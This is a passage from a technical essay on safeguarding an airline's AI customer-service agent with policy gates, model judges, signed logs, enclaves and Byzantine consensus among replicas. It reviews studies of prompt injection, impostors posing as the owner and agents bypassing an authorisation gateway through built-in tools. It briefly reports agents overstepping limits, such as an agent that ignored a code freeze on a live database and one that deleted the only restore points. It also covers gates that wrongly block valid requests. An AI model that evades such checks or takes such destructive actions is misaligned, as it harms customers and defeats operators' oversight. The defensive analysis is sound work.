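The reply is much weaker when a customer wants proof from the airline. A dishonest operator can forge an attestation by buying a server, extracting the key in its own office and signing whatever it likes, without breaking into anyone's data centre. Chuang and colleagues found this problem in blockchain services that accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is.

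As a remedy, some services described by Chuang and colleagues now verify that a processor belongs to a known cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors from an approved list. This makes forgery harder, but outsiders then have to trust the cloud company's physical security. An attestation from a server in the airline's own building would therefore be weak evidence in a refund dispute. One from a listed machine at a large cloud company would be much stronger, if the machine has the latest fixes and the customer trusts that company to keep the airline's staff away from it.

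## What consensus among replicas guarantees and what it does not

An enclave lets outsiders trust a chip maker, and often a cloud company, instead of the operator. Byzantine consensus spreads the trust across several parties. For a shared refund ledger, these could be the airline, its payment company, a partner airline and the company that runs the booking system, each running a replica on its own machines.

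All four replicas run the same program. If the program always gives the same result for the same input, and the replicas start with the same data and apply the same requests in the same order, their ledgers stay identical. The hard part is agreeing on one version and one order of the requests when one replica may send false or contradictory messages.

### Why one traitor takes four replicas

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) compares the replicas to generals camped around a city, who must all follow the same plan even though some may be traitors. It shows that coping with one traitor requires at least four generals in total.

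To see why three are too few, suppose the airline sends each refund request to only two other companies. The payment company hears "40 dollars" from the airline, but the partner says it heard "400 dollars". Either the partner is lying or the airline sent two different requests, and the payment company can't tell which. It must record 40 dollars in case the partner is lying, because an honest airline's request must go through. By the same reasoning, the partner must record the amount it heard from the airline. If the airline did send two different requests, the two honest companies end up with different ledgers.

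A fourth replica solves this. The three recipients tell one another what the airline sent, and each records the majority amount. If one recipient lies, each of the others still has two matching reports. If the airline lies, all three recipients are honest and work from the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

Lamport and colleagues show that digital signatures reduce the number of replicas needed to tolerate one traitor from four to three, because an airline that signed both "40 dollars" and "400 dollars" would expose itself. But their method requires each replica to detect when a message is missing. In practice that means setting a deadline, and an attacker who can slow the network can make an honest replica miss it. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) introduced a protocol, usually called PBFT, in which delays cannot make honest replicas disagree.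 It needs four replicas to tolerate one traitor, even with signatures.

### Quorums, safety and liveness

Let n be the number of replicas and f the largest number of faulty ones that the system must tolerate. The replicas must be able to proceed after n − f of them respond, because f might stay silent. But the silent ones may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the responses could come from faulty replicas. The honest responses must still outnumber the faulty ones:

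(n − f) − f > f, so n ≥ 3f + 1

With n = 3f + 1, a decision takes a quorum of 2f + 1 matching votes. Any two quorums have at least

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

replicas in common. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is honest. With four replicas, any two groups of three share at least two members, and one of those is honest. An honest replica never votes for two different entries at the same position in the ledger, so two conflicting entries cannot both get three votes.

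This argument is the basis of the protocol's safety, the guarantee that no two honest replicas decide differently. Liveness is the guarantee that the replicas eventually reach a decision. PBFT remains safe however slow the network is, but its liveness requires that message delays do not grow indefinitely. An attacker who floods the network could therefore delay refunds, but could not make the payment company's ledger differ from the partner's.

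Protocols such as Paxos and Raft tolerate only crash faults, in which a replica stops but never sends anything false. They need 2f + 1 replicas to tolerate f crashes, so three replicas can tolerate one. Any two majorities of those three may share only one replica, but that is enough to prevent conflicting decisions if no replica ever sends conflicting votes.

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, treat language model errors as crash faults and so use this smaller number, 2f + 1. The comparison is misleading because a crashed replica sends nothing, while a mistaken model sends a wrong answer. A panel of 2f + 1 models can still outvote f wrong answers if one program collects all the votes, but this is ensemble checking, and everyone must trust the program's operator to count correctly. The paper's estimate that a vote among five models, each wrong 5 percent of the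 time, would be wrong only 0.11 percent of the time also assumes that their errors are independent.

### What the protocol costs

In PBFT, one replica acts as the primary and proposes the order of requests. With four replicas and no faults, a refund goes through three phases:

- Pre-prepare: the primary gives the request a position in the ledger and sends this proposal to the other three replicas (3 messages).
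- Prepare: each of those three tells every other replica that it has accepted the proposal (9 messages).
- Commit: once a replica has the proposal and two matching prepare messages, it tells every other replica that it is ready to commit (12 messages).

A replica carries out the refund when it has three matching commit messages, which can include its own. The requester waits for two matching replies, because at most one of them can come from a faulty replica. If the primary stops responding or sends contradictory proposals, the other replicas replace it. The prepare phase fixes the order of requests under one primary, and the commit phase preserves that order if the primary changes.

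The three phases take 24 messages, not counting the original request and the replies. For n replicas the total is

(n − 1) + (n − 1)² + n(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1)

so it grows roughly with the square of the number of replicas.

| Faults tolerated | Replicas needed for crash faults | Replicas needed for Byzantine faults | Byzantine quorum | PBFT messages per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
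| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 84 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 180 |

These messages are small, and ordinary software can handle them quickly. Castro and Liskov built a replicated file system that was only 3 percent slower than a standard one without replicas. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) reports later tests with four and seven replicas, where the system ranged from 2 percent faster to 24 percent slower. Companies in different cities would also have to wait for several rounds of messages between them, though this would probably take less time than one call to a large model. If every replica has to run a model, the airline pays for four model calls instead of one, which is likely to cost far more than the messages.

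### When all four replicas are wrong

Suppose a customer with an insured $400 ticket asks to cancel because "my mother isn't well", but the insurance covers only the passenger's own illness. The four companies all run the same model, which wrongly accepts the reason. The primary proposes the cancellation, the other three replicas accept it, and all four vote to commit. Every replica followed the protocol, but the ledger now contains a refund that has four valid signatures and breaks the rules.

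If each wrong approval counts as a fault, four replicas are faulty. The protocol tolerates only one, so its guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee does hold if only breaches of the protocol count as faults, but it covers only agreement. Either way, the airline can't tell from the replicas' agreement whether the refund was correct.

Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They also point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to their problem ensures only that all processors use the same value. Castro and Liskov state that their method cannot mask a software error that occurs at all replicas at once, and that replication has little benefit when failures are strongly correlated.

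He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, propose a separate limit for such errors. Let e be the largest number of replicas that follow the protocol and still approve the same invalid action. (In their model, e is a statistical bound, which the true number may exceed with some small chosen probability.) A bad cancellation can then collect at most f + e votes, so the number of votes required, q, must satisfy

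q > f + e

With four replicas, f = 1 and q = 3, so e can be at most 1. The system can withstand one traitor and one mistaken model, but a second mistaken model would give the bad cancellation the third vote it needs. Requiring all four votes would raise the limit on e to 2, but one unresponsive replica could then block every refund.

If the replicas run identical models, all n − f honest ones may make the same mistake, so e = n − f. The formula then requires q to be greater than n, but there are only n votes, so adding more copies of the model cannot help. Different models may lower e, but their errors are correlated too, so the companies would have to measure e on past cases.

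*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives an example of consensus making matters worse. An agent that has to free disk space finds a folder called "active", assumes it holds backups in progress and orders its deletion. The folder actually holds the only restore points for a live database. The order is well formed and the agent has permission to give it, so a consensus protocol would delete the folder on every replica.

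The proposed remedy is a panel of models that judges each change before it runs. The panel combines different model families and roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, and some roles can veto a change. In a test based on 500 infrastructure changes, a single judge approved 18.5 percent of the unsafe ones, while the panel approved 0.3 percent. The panel's median delay was 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. These figures exclude ambiguous changes, on which a panel would probably do worse. The results support carefully designed ensemble checking, because the benefit came from how the models judged the changes rather than from replicating the decision.

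### Why honest replicas of a model can differ

PBFT requires deterministic replicas, which always produce the same result from the same state and input. Language models usually fail this requirement, partly because the software typically picks each word at random from the likely candidates. An operator can set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always takes the most probable word, but the answers may still differ.

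Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. A computer gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. The customer's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When two words are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

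In one experiment, a large Qwen model was asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Neither is wrong, but comparing hashes of these answers across replicas would show a disagreement and make an honest replica look faulty.

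After the researchers rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The researchers had not put much effort into making it fast, so it could probably be sped up.

With deterministic inference, all replicas should produce the same text, so a replica that disagrees has a fault, a different setup or a dishonest owner. But determinism does not make the shared answer correct, and it requires the replicas to be very similar. Thinking Machines notes that results can still change with the type of chip or the software version. To protect against shared bugs, Castro and Liskov recommend using different operating systems and different implementations of the service. A group of companies that runs models in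 its replicas therefore has to choose between exact comparison, which needs identical models, and protection against shared mistakes, which needs different ones.

There are two ways around this. The replicas can compare only a short decision, such as "approve" or "reject", so that differences in wording do not matter. Or one party can run the model once and submit its output as a request, which the replicas then check with ordinary code. The second option takes less computation, but the replicas can't verify that the output came from the model.

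### The case for consensus among models

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, make the case for using consensus against the failures of AI models themselves. John deVadoss works for a blockchain industry group and Matthias Artzt for Deutsche Bank. They argue that the usual protections are too weak. Attackers get around a model's refusals with cleverly worded prompts, mathematical proofs of correct behaviour do not scale to large models, and a single monitor leaves the system without a backup if it misses something. So they assume that any model may fail or deceive, and treat it as a possibly faulty replica.

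In the paper's design, four separate models receive the same input, and the system acts only if at least three agree. The models should come from different vendors, have different architectures and training data, and run on different hardware. They should be unable to affect one another except through the vote. A supervisor can restart or replace a model that the others keep outvoting. The paper cites the Space Shuttle as a precedent. It had four computers running the same software in step and a fifth running independently written software, in case a bug affected all four.

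The argument is sound for a failure that affects only one module. If an attacker takes over one vendor's model, or an update breaks it, the other three can stop it from issuing a refund, which is an advantage over a single model. Consensus is less useful against instructions planted in a customer message, since all four modules have to read that message. The attack then fails only if enough of the models resist it.

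One of the paper's examples shows the danger of trusting the majority. Four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake, so the car drives on. The paper presents this as a success, but the vote would be the same if the object were a person and only the fifth module had recognised it. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge elsewhere that a majority rule can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects. For the airline, this is another reason to set the threshold according to how serious each kind of error would be.

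Agreement also depends on how many votes the system requires. The paper proposes letting a system with five modules act once three or four approve. Three is too few if one module may be malicious, because two groups of three can share just one module, and that module could vote for conflicting actions.

deVadoss and Artzt are candid about other drawbacks. Tolerating one fault takes up to four times the computation, the voting adds delay, and the extra software can have bugs of its own. Sending the same personal data to every module conflicts with the European principle of using as little of it as possible. They also concede that modules with a common bias "could consistently agree on a bad decision". The paper contains no experiments, so it leaves open how often diverse models would avoid that.

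### What happens when agents try to agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of language models can reach agreement. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In each round it sent the others a number and a short justification, read theirs, and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then had the same number, which had to be one of their starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any number.

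Even without traitors, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded. The Qwen model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs, and the one with 8 billion in 15.8 percent. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6 percent of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3 percent. The larger model's success rate fell from 75.4 to 59.1 percent when its instructions mentioned that there might be traitors, although there were none. Adding between one and four traitors to eight honest agents made success rarer still. The groups lost liveness, mostly running out of time and seldom settling on a wrong number.

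These agents negotiated in plain text instead of running a consensus protocol. Without traitors, ordinary code could solve their task in one round, for instance by having every agent adopt the smallest number. The models were also small, and much stronger ones may do better. The experiment is therefore evidence against leaving agreement to the agents' conversation, not against PBFT. An airline with several agents should have software count their votes.

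*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested what a small amount of such software can do. It used 15 honest agents, based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and a growing number of traitors. The 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven traitors in this setup, but the agents often failed with far fewer. The study then added a classical filter. If there may be B traitors, the software removes the B smallest and B largest numbers an agent receives before the agent sees them. For example, if the numbers are 1, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 49, and B is 2, the agent sees only 21, 22 and 23, so it has little reason to move far from the other honest agents.

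When every agent could communicate with every other, the filter raised success to about 100 percent. With two traitors, the agents succeeded in all runs with the filter and in 0 to 80 percent of runs without it, depending on the temperature. The filter also worked when the researchers set B to 6 but there were four traitors, two or none, which is useful because a defender rarely knows the exact number. Each of these figures comes from only ten runs, but the effect is large. On a network where some agents could not communicate directly, the filter added little because the agents already agreed most of the time.

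The filter kept working even with more traitors than the bound allows. This is consistent with the bound, which means only that some attack will succeed. The traitors in this experiment had instructions to push towards very high or very low numbers, which the filter is designed to remove, and they did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that a subtler traitor could propose numbers within the honest range. The method also needs answers that software can sort. It could help agents agree on a refund amount, but not on an explanation of the baggage rules, because explanations can't be ranked from smallest to largest.

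*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favourable result. Groups of seven agents did well even when six were "malicious", far more than the classical limit of two. In the best version, the agents' average accuracy rose from 14 percent, when only one agent was right, to 100 percent.

The "malicious" agents here are weak models that make mistakes but don't try to deceive anyone. The researchers paired strong and weak models, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and chose ten questions per task that the strong models usually got right and the weak ones often got wrong. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which uses the same measures, calls such agents "non-adversarial".

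The method also depends on knowing how confident each agent is, because agents adopt the answer of a more confident neighbour and the group picks the answer with the highest average confidence. In the best version, a classifier trained on right and wrong answers estimates this confidence from the model's internal activity. When the models stated their own confidence instead, accuracy on a safety task rose only from 26 to 30 percent. A real traitor could claim complete confidence, and a dishonest company could report any reading it liked from a model on its own machines. The method may help one operator find the best answer among its own models, but it can't replace the 3f + 1 bound between companies that don't trust each other.

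| Study | Task | Faulty agents | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Choose one of the starting numbers | Models told to prevent agreement | Same valid number | 41.6% with no faulty agents |
| Anand and Pappas | Settle on any number from 0 to 50 | Models told to push towards the extremes | Same number | With two faulty agents: 0–80% without the filter, 100% with it |
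| Zheng and colleagues | Answer selected questions | Weaker models | Correct answers | With six of seven faulty: 14% → 100% |

The three results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The first two measured agreement on a number that has no right or wrong value, while the third measured correct answers and included no participants that lie. None of the three tested the case that matters most to the airline, where several models must judge a customer's request correctly while one of the parties tries to cheat.

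### A record shared by several companies

Consensus is most useful when several organisations need one record or joint decision and none will let another keep it by itself, as with the shared refund ledger. One airline might have sold the refunded ticket for another's flight, so each would gain if the other paid. With four replicas, the airline cannot delete or rewrite an entry by itself, or show its partner one version and the payment company another. The other three replicas can continue if the airline's machines are down.

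Only the airline's agent needs to call a language model, which it does once to propose a cancellation. Each company's replica then runs the same policy gate on the shared booking record and votes to commit only if the gate allows the cancellation. Because the gate is ordinary code, this avoids differing answers and the cost of four model calls. If a case takes judgment, as the mother's illness does, the replicas can agree only on what a model or an employee has decided.

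The benefit depends on how independent the companies are. If the airline ran all four replicas itself, an employee with access to every machine could change them all, and the ledger would be little better evidence than the airline's own log. Castro and Liskov therefore call for a different administrator and a different password for each replica. Parties that could fail together should count as one toward the limit f, so a replica run by the airline's subsidiary adds no protection against a dishonest airline.

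With four replicas, two companies that collude exceed the limit. They would still need a third vote to enter a false refund, but they could get the two honest companies to accept different entries. Tolerating two dishonest companies takes seven replicas, and it may be hard to find seven suitable companies willing to run one.

Sharing the ledger also exposes the data in it. Castro and Liskov note that their protocol does not protect privacy, because a faulty replica can leak whatever it holds, and replicas generally need readable data to carry out requests. Every company that checks a cancellation would see the passenger's booking. If all of them already trust the payment company to keep an honest record, they can let it hold the only ledger and avoid this exposure and most of the cost.

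## What the light components achieve together

A policy gate cannot settle questions of judgment, model judges tend to make the same mistakes, and a signed log may omit events. The way the airline connects these three components determines how much of each weakness remains. The most important choice is which program holds the credentials (passwords or keys) for the booking and payment systems.

### Giving the credentials only to the gate

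In a simple deployment, the agent's software holds these credentials and consults the gate before using them. A bug or a successful attack can make it skip that step. In the combined design, the agent's software has no such credentials. A small separate service contains the gate, holds the only credentials that can change a booking, and writes the log. A cancellation then takes these steps:

1. The model requests the cancellation, and the agent's software forwards the request to the service.
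2. The gate reads the booking and applies the coded rules. If a rule forbids the cancellation, the service logs the refusal and returns the reason.
3. If the case depends on a question that code cannot decide, model judges consider it, and an employee decides if they disagree.
4. The customer confirms the cancellation on a screen that the agent does not control.
5. The service writes a signed log entry and waits until the log has stored it.
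6. The service sends the cancellation to the booking system and logs the result.

*Proof of Execution* explains why the log entry has to come before the change. Its design divides the service into a gateway that decides, an effector that makes the change, and a recorder that signs and stores the entries. A lemma about completeness then rests on three conditions:

- Only the effector's credentials can make a lasting change.
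- The effector reports each change to the recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement before making it.
- Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

If these conditions hold, every change m has a log entry e such that

Seal(e) < Commit(m)

which means that the recorder stored the entry before the change took effect. The proof is short. Every change has to go through the effector, the effector cannot proceed without an acknowledgement, and nobody can forge one.

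The same arrangement therefore supplies both complete mediation and a complete log. The agent cannot change a booking without leaving an entry, which matters because an auditor cannot confirm compliance from a log that the agent's own software can bypass. But if the booking system crashes just after step 5, the log contains a cancellation that never happened, so the airline still needs the result from step 6 and a nightly comparison with the payment company's records.

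The lemma covers only the changes that the airline has put under the effector's control, which do not include promises made in the chat. The log is independent of the agent but not of the airline, which matters if a customer distrusts the airline.

### What can still go wrong

*Proof of Execution* also expresses its guarantee as a bound. If the gateway and recorder are intact, an attacker's chance of getting a valid record for a forbidden execution is at most

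ε_crypto + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term stands for forged signatures and hash collisions. The other three describe failures in how the airline runs the system:

- **ε_tc (trace completeness):** a change escaped the log, for instance because someone leaked a key or an old staff account could still issue refunds.
- **ε_dep (dependencies):** a decision relied on something the log did not capture, such as a flight status that has since changed, so an auditor who repeats the decision may get a different answer.
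- **ε_clock (clock):** the recorder's clock ran backwards, which could affect the 24-hour rule.

The paper does not estimate these three terms, and stronger cryptography cannot reduce them. As long as the signatures remain secure, nearly all the remaining risk comes from these terms. An airline would probably gain more from searching for other accounts that can issue refunds than from improving its hash chain. Call-centre staff also need to issue refunds, so they should use the same service.

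The extra work adds little overhead. In a prototype on one machine, deciding, signing and storing added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. A typical record of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression, not counting the documents and tool results that an auditor would need to repeat the decisions.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, built a similar gateway and tested it with two agent programs whose built-in tools for commands, files and web access were left on. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway.

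Kodathala proposes three remedies. The weakest is a program that searches the agent's configuration for overlapping tools. A stronger one is a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is a credential broker, in which the agent refers to a password by name and the gateway fills it in only after authorising the call.

By default, aiAuthZ only returns a verdict and leaves the agent's software to carry out the call. Its log then records what the gateway allowed, which may differ from what happened, and the lemma does not apply. An operator can get much closer to the lemma's conditions by having the gateway forward the calls itself and keep the passwords.

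aiAuthZ also checks who is asking. Each user message carries a code computed with that user's secret key, and a tool call must refer to a recent verified message. A planted sentence such as "the owner has approved this" therefore gives an attacker no authority. The airline's customers won't sign their messages, but the gate can take their identity from the website's login instead of the conversation. This does not stop a planted instruction from misusing the permissions that the logged-in customer already has.

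### Which cases the judges should see

The coded rules should come first, and no judge should be able to overrule them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adopts this order for self-improving agents, where a rejection by code overrides a model's approval. A customer who persuades a judge to approve an ineligible refund then still does not get it. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) adds a queue for human review as a third outcome alongside "allow" and "deny". Actions that the system does not recognise also go to this queue.

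For the airline, two judges could compare "my mother isn't well" with the terms of the customer's insurance. If both approve, the request goes to the customer for confirmation. If they disagree, an employee decides.

A gate and a judge are a better pair than two judges because their mistakes overlap less. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this with 174 coded rules and four model judges on 1,119 agent actions, of which 560 deserved blocking. The rules missed 13.4 percent of those 560, and one judge missed 10.5 percent. Both missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent both missed 5.2 percent, compared with the 1.1 percent expected from independent errors.

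Yang converts such results into a number of independent checks:

n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the share of dangerous actions that every check misses, and g is the geometric mean of the checks' separate miss rates. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to 2.06 independent checks, while the two judges together were equivalent to 1.32. Across all pairs, the rules with a judge ranged from 1.80 to 2.13, and two judges ranged from 1.21 to 1.57.

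A check's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

Yang's results have important limits. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the checks. The rules missed 52.9 percent of cases involving cloud systems and software deployment, so a check can be weak even when its mistakes differ from its partner's. Every check missed most of the cases in another team's collection of risky commands, and the errors of rules and judges overlapped more there. These rules search the text of an action for patterns, while the airline's gate reads facts from a database. The gate's mistakes probably resemble a judge's even less, though nobody has measured that.

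The results also depend on whether a person is available to review the difficult cases. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. It missed 1.4 percent if those referrals count as catches and 9.8 percent if they count as misses. An airline that sends disagreements to an employee should therefore make sure the employee has time to read them.

Judges are also slower than code when both can do the job. *NOMOS* compared its gate with a model that read the conversation before each change. Task success did not differ significantly, but runs with the model took 74 percent longer and required 347 model calls for checking over 250 conversations. When a locally run model did the checking, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts was 16 percentage points lower than with the gate.

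### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the airline's agent receives 10,000 requests and attempts a wrong action on 300 of them. Code can decide 80 percent of those 300 cases, and the gate has the right rules and facts, so it blocks all 240. The judges catch 60 percent of wrong actions, whether or not code can decide them.

Judges alone miss 40 percent of the 300, which leaves 120 wrong actions. The gate alone leaves the 60 that code cannot decide. With both, the judges miss 40 percent of those 60, which leaves 24. In general, with W wrong actions, a share d that code can decide and a share c that the judges catch, the number left is

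- W(1 − c) with judges alone
- W(1 − d) with the gate alone
- W(1 − d)(1 − c) with both

The gate beats the judges whenever d is larger than c. If code can decide only 20 percent of the wrong actions, the ranking reverses:

| Components | Wrong actions left if code can decide 80% | Wrong actions left if code can decide 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 |
| Judges | 120 | 120 |
| Gate | 60 | 240 |
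| Gate and judges | 24 | 96 |
| Gate and judges, plus a signed log, an enclave or identical replicas | 24 | 96 |

The last row does not change because none of those additions alters the decision. A log records the 24 wrong refunds, which may help the airline recover some of the money. An enclave can prove that the published gate and judges let them through. Identical replicas apply the same rules, so they approve the same 24.

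An operator has to estimate d from its own errors. The 74 percent of requirements that Hong and colleagues could enforce in code is only a rough guide, because a requirement that agents rarely break contributes little to d. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, gates raised success by 12.4 percentage points over all 50 tasks, but by 30 points on eight tasks selected for this kind of error. An airline that tests its gate only on known violations will therefore overestimate how much it improves overall success.

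### False blocks and shared mistakes

The example so far leaves out the 9,700 valid requests. Suppose that 20 percent of them also need judgment and that the judges wrongly reject 10 percent of the valid requests they see. As in the earlier example with three judges, a wrong refund costs $400, a final rejection costs $100 and an employee's review costs $5. Adding judges to the gate stops 36 wrong refunds in the 80 percent case and saves $14,400. But the judges also reject 194 of the 1,940 valid requests that reach them. If rejections are final, that costs $19,400, and the airline would be better off without the judges. If an employee reviews all 230 rejected requests, the cost is only $1,150.

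If the judges saw every valid request instead, they would wrongly reject 970. This is a good reason to send them only what code cannot decide, but then they never see the wrong actions that the gate lets through by mistake. If an error in the rules lets through 12 of the 240 wrong actions that the gate should have blocked, 36 wrong actions remain instead of 24. The airline can look for such errors by having the judges or an employee read a random sample of the actions that the gate allows.

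Gates also block valid requests. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), an external policy layer denied 4.7 percent of permissible requests. At that rate, the airline's gate would refuse about 450 valid requests, and having employees correct these errors would cost about $2,300. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) reports that stronger enforcement reduced task completion by 3.8 percentage points. On a banking benchmark, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but the attacks would have failed even without it. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100 to 80 percent for both models tested.

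Software can correct some refused requests. *LEANGUARD* searches for a nearby call that the rules allow. It found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, typically within 2 milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran the search on recorded refusals, so they do not know how much it would help an agent in live use.

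The combination can be weaker than the example suggests if the code and the judges miss the same wrong actions. The figure of 24 is right only if the judges do as well on the cases code cannot decide as on the rest, but those cases may be the hardest. Judges who miss 120 of the 300 wrong actions could miss all 60 of the undecidable ones, and they would then catch nothing that the gate misses. The airline should therefore test its judges specifically on the cases it plans to send them.

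Also requiring a second judge's approval would cut the 24 to about 10 if the judges' errors were independent. About 16 would remain if the errors had a correlation of 0.43, the median Yang found between judges when referrals to a human counted as misses.

### What happens when researchers remove a component

The most direct way to learn what a component contributes is to remove it and rerun the tests. Few studies do this for combinations of the light components.

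*Agent-Sentry* provides one of the better comparisons. Its first check is a classifier, trained on past runs, that looks at the sequence of tool calls and where their inputs came from. Its second is a list of known values from trusted sources. A judge sees only what these two cannot settle. The researchers replayed 5,380 recorded runs:

| Checks in use | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
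|---|---|---|
| All three | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Without the judge | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| Judge alone, tuned instructions | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Judge alone, untuned instructions | 75.5% | 82.0% |

The second row leaves out the 3.1 percent of runs that the first two checks could not settle, so its results look slightly better than they were. The judge mainly reduced false blocks, since the other two checks already stopped nearly all the attacks. A well-tuned judge did about as well alone, but its results depended heavily on its instructions, and none of these attacks targeted it. The full system also allowed only 64.4 percent of legitimate runs on the original benchmark tasks, which it had not seen in training.

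*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) removes three components in turn from a system that approves high-risk changes. With one evaluator instead of several different ones, 61 of 200 malformed proposals would have gone ahead. Without limits on its standing permissions, the agent could have carried out all 300 attempts to exceed an approval, which is good evidence for keeping credentials away from it. Without the linked record, the system still blocked actions, but auditors could reconstruct only 52.1 percent of cases instead of 99.9 percent. The researchers injected these failures themselves, so the figures show what each component does, not how often an operator would need it.

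Checks on identity can matter as much as checks on the action. In Kodathala's test, the full gateway blocked all nine cases taken from a study in which people tried to mislead agents. A version that checked the details of each action but not who had asked for it blocked four, because the other five involved someone posing as the owner. A version with only delegated permissions blocked none. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, by contrast, cryptographic identity stopped only eight requests that the policy layer had missed. The results differ largely because many of the attacks in Kodathala's test came from impostors asking for otherwise permitted actions.

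The full system in *ToolFence* (2026) reduced the attack success rate from 45.4 to 5.1 percent. Removing its cache of earlier decisions did not change the reduced rate but doubled calls to a judge, from 0.9 to 1.8 per task. An operator could therefore remove a component that only saves judge calls without losing protection.

Satcha goes further in *Multi-layer governance architecture experiment for LLMs*, a small experiment posted on a forum, and concludes that every layer is necessary. The program has three layers around a language model: a filter for hostile prompts, a layer that scores risk and decides, and a check that the decision matches the expected behaviour. Over 73 tests, no pair of layers "maintained system integrity", and each missing layer led to a different kind of failure. With all three, the system refused more as the attacker applied more pressure.

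This is weak evidence for the airline's design. Satcha built both the program and the tests, and doesn't report a separate failure rate for each pair. A system that refuses more under pressure may also refuse honest customers more often. The program also has no equivalent of a gate that alone holds the credentials.

None of these studies tests a customer-service agent with the gate, the judges and the log removed one at a time. An airline could do this itself, following the design in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a study of an assistant for electricity-grid control rooms. The researchers switch off one protection at a time, such as the list of permitted tools or the approval step, and repeat the tasks that use it. They also test the model without the protections, and the protections with a simple rule-based program in place of the model.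 The airline should run these tests on a copy of its booking system, since some wrong refunds will go through.

### Three kinds of product

The design works best for an agent that acts through a short list of tools. The airline's gate can settle most questions about cancellations by checking the booking database. An office agent can use the same structure if only the gate can send mail and change shared files. Its work often depends on instructions in incoming messages, so code in the gate will decide fewer cases. The employee using the agent can resolve many of the others by confirming the recipient and the attachment.

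A text-only assistant has no bookings to change, and its errors are closer to the 20 percent column of the example. In tests of *LEANGUARD* on customer service and travel, attacks that did harm through the agent's words still succeeded in 30.2 percent of runs with the gate, compared with 41.0 percent without it. Judges must therefore do most of the checking, and if they disagree, the assistant can hand the customer to an employee. The idea behind the completeness lemma still applies. If only the logging service can deliver a reply, the log contains every reply a customer received.

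A coding agent is the hardest to gate because it can run almost any command. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes commands that are recognisably dangerous, such as deleting a whole disk, from commands whose danger depends on their purpose. For example, the same command can report usage statistics or send stolen data to an attacker. On a test set mostly of the second kind, coded rules classified 48 percent of actions correctly and four judges about 84 percent. Adding rules for cloud services raised the rules' accuracy to 56 percent but did not improve it on databases, monitoring or software packages.

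It makes more sense to let a coding agent work freely on an isolated copy that has no live data, no production credentials and no open network access. The gate then controls only what leaves the copy, such as publishing a package or deploying a new version. Code can check that the tests passed and that a named person approved the exact version. This arrangement would have protected Lemkin's live database even though the agent ignored the code freeze. Judges and a human reviewer still have to assess whether the new code does what it should.

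## What is lost without enclaves and consensus, and who needs them

The gate, the judges and the log can all run on ordinary machines under the airline's control. That control is also the weakness of the design, because outsiders cannot check what the airline or its suppliers do with it. Enclaves and consensus address this problem. An operator that leaves them out gives up five guarantees:

| Guarantee | Component that gave it | What could happen without it | What remains |
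|---|---|---|---|
| The host cannot read prompts | Enclave | A technician copies passengers' travel dates and medical reasons for cancelling from memory | The host's contract, its access controls and outside audits |
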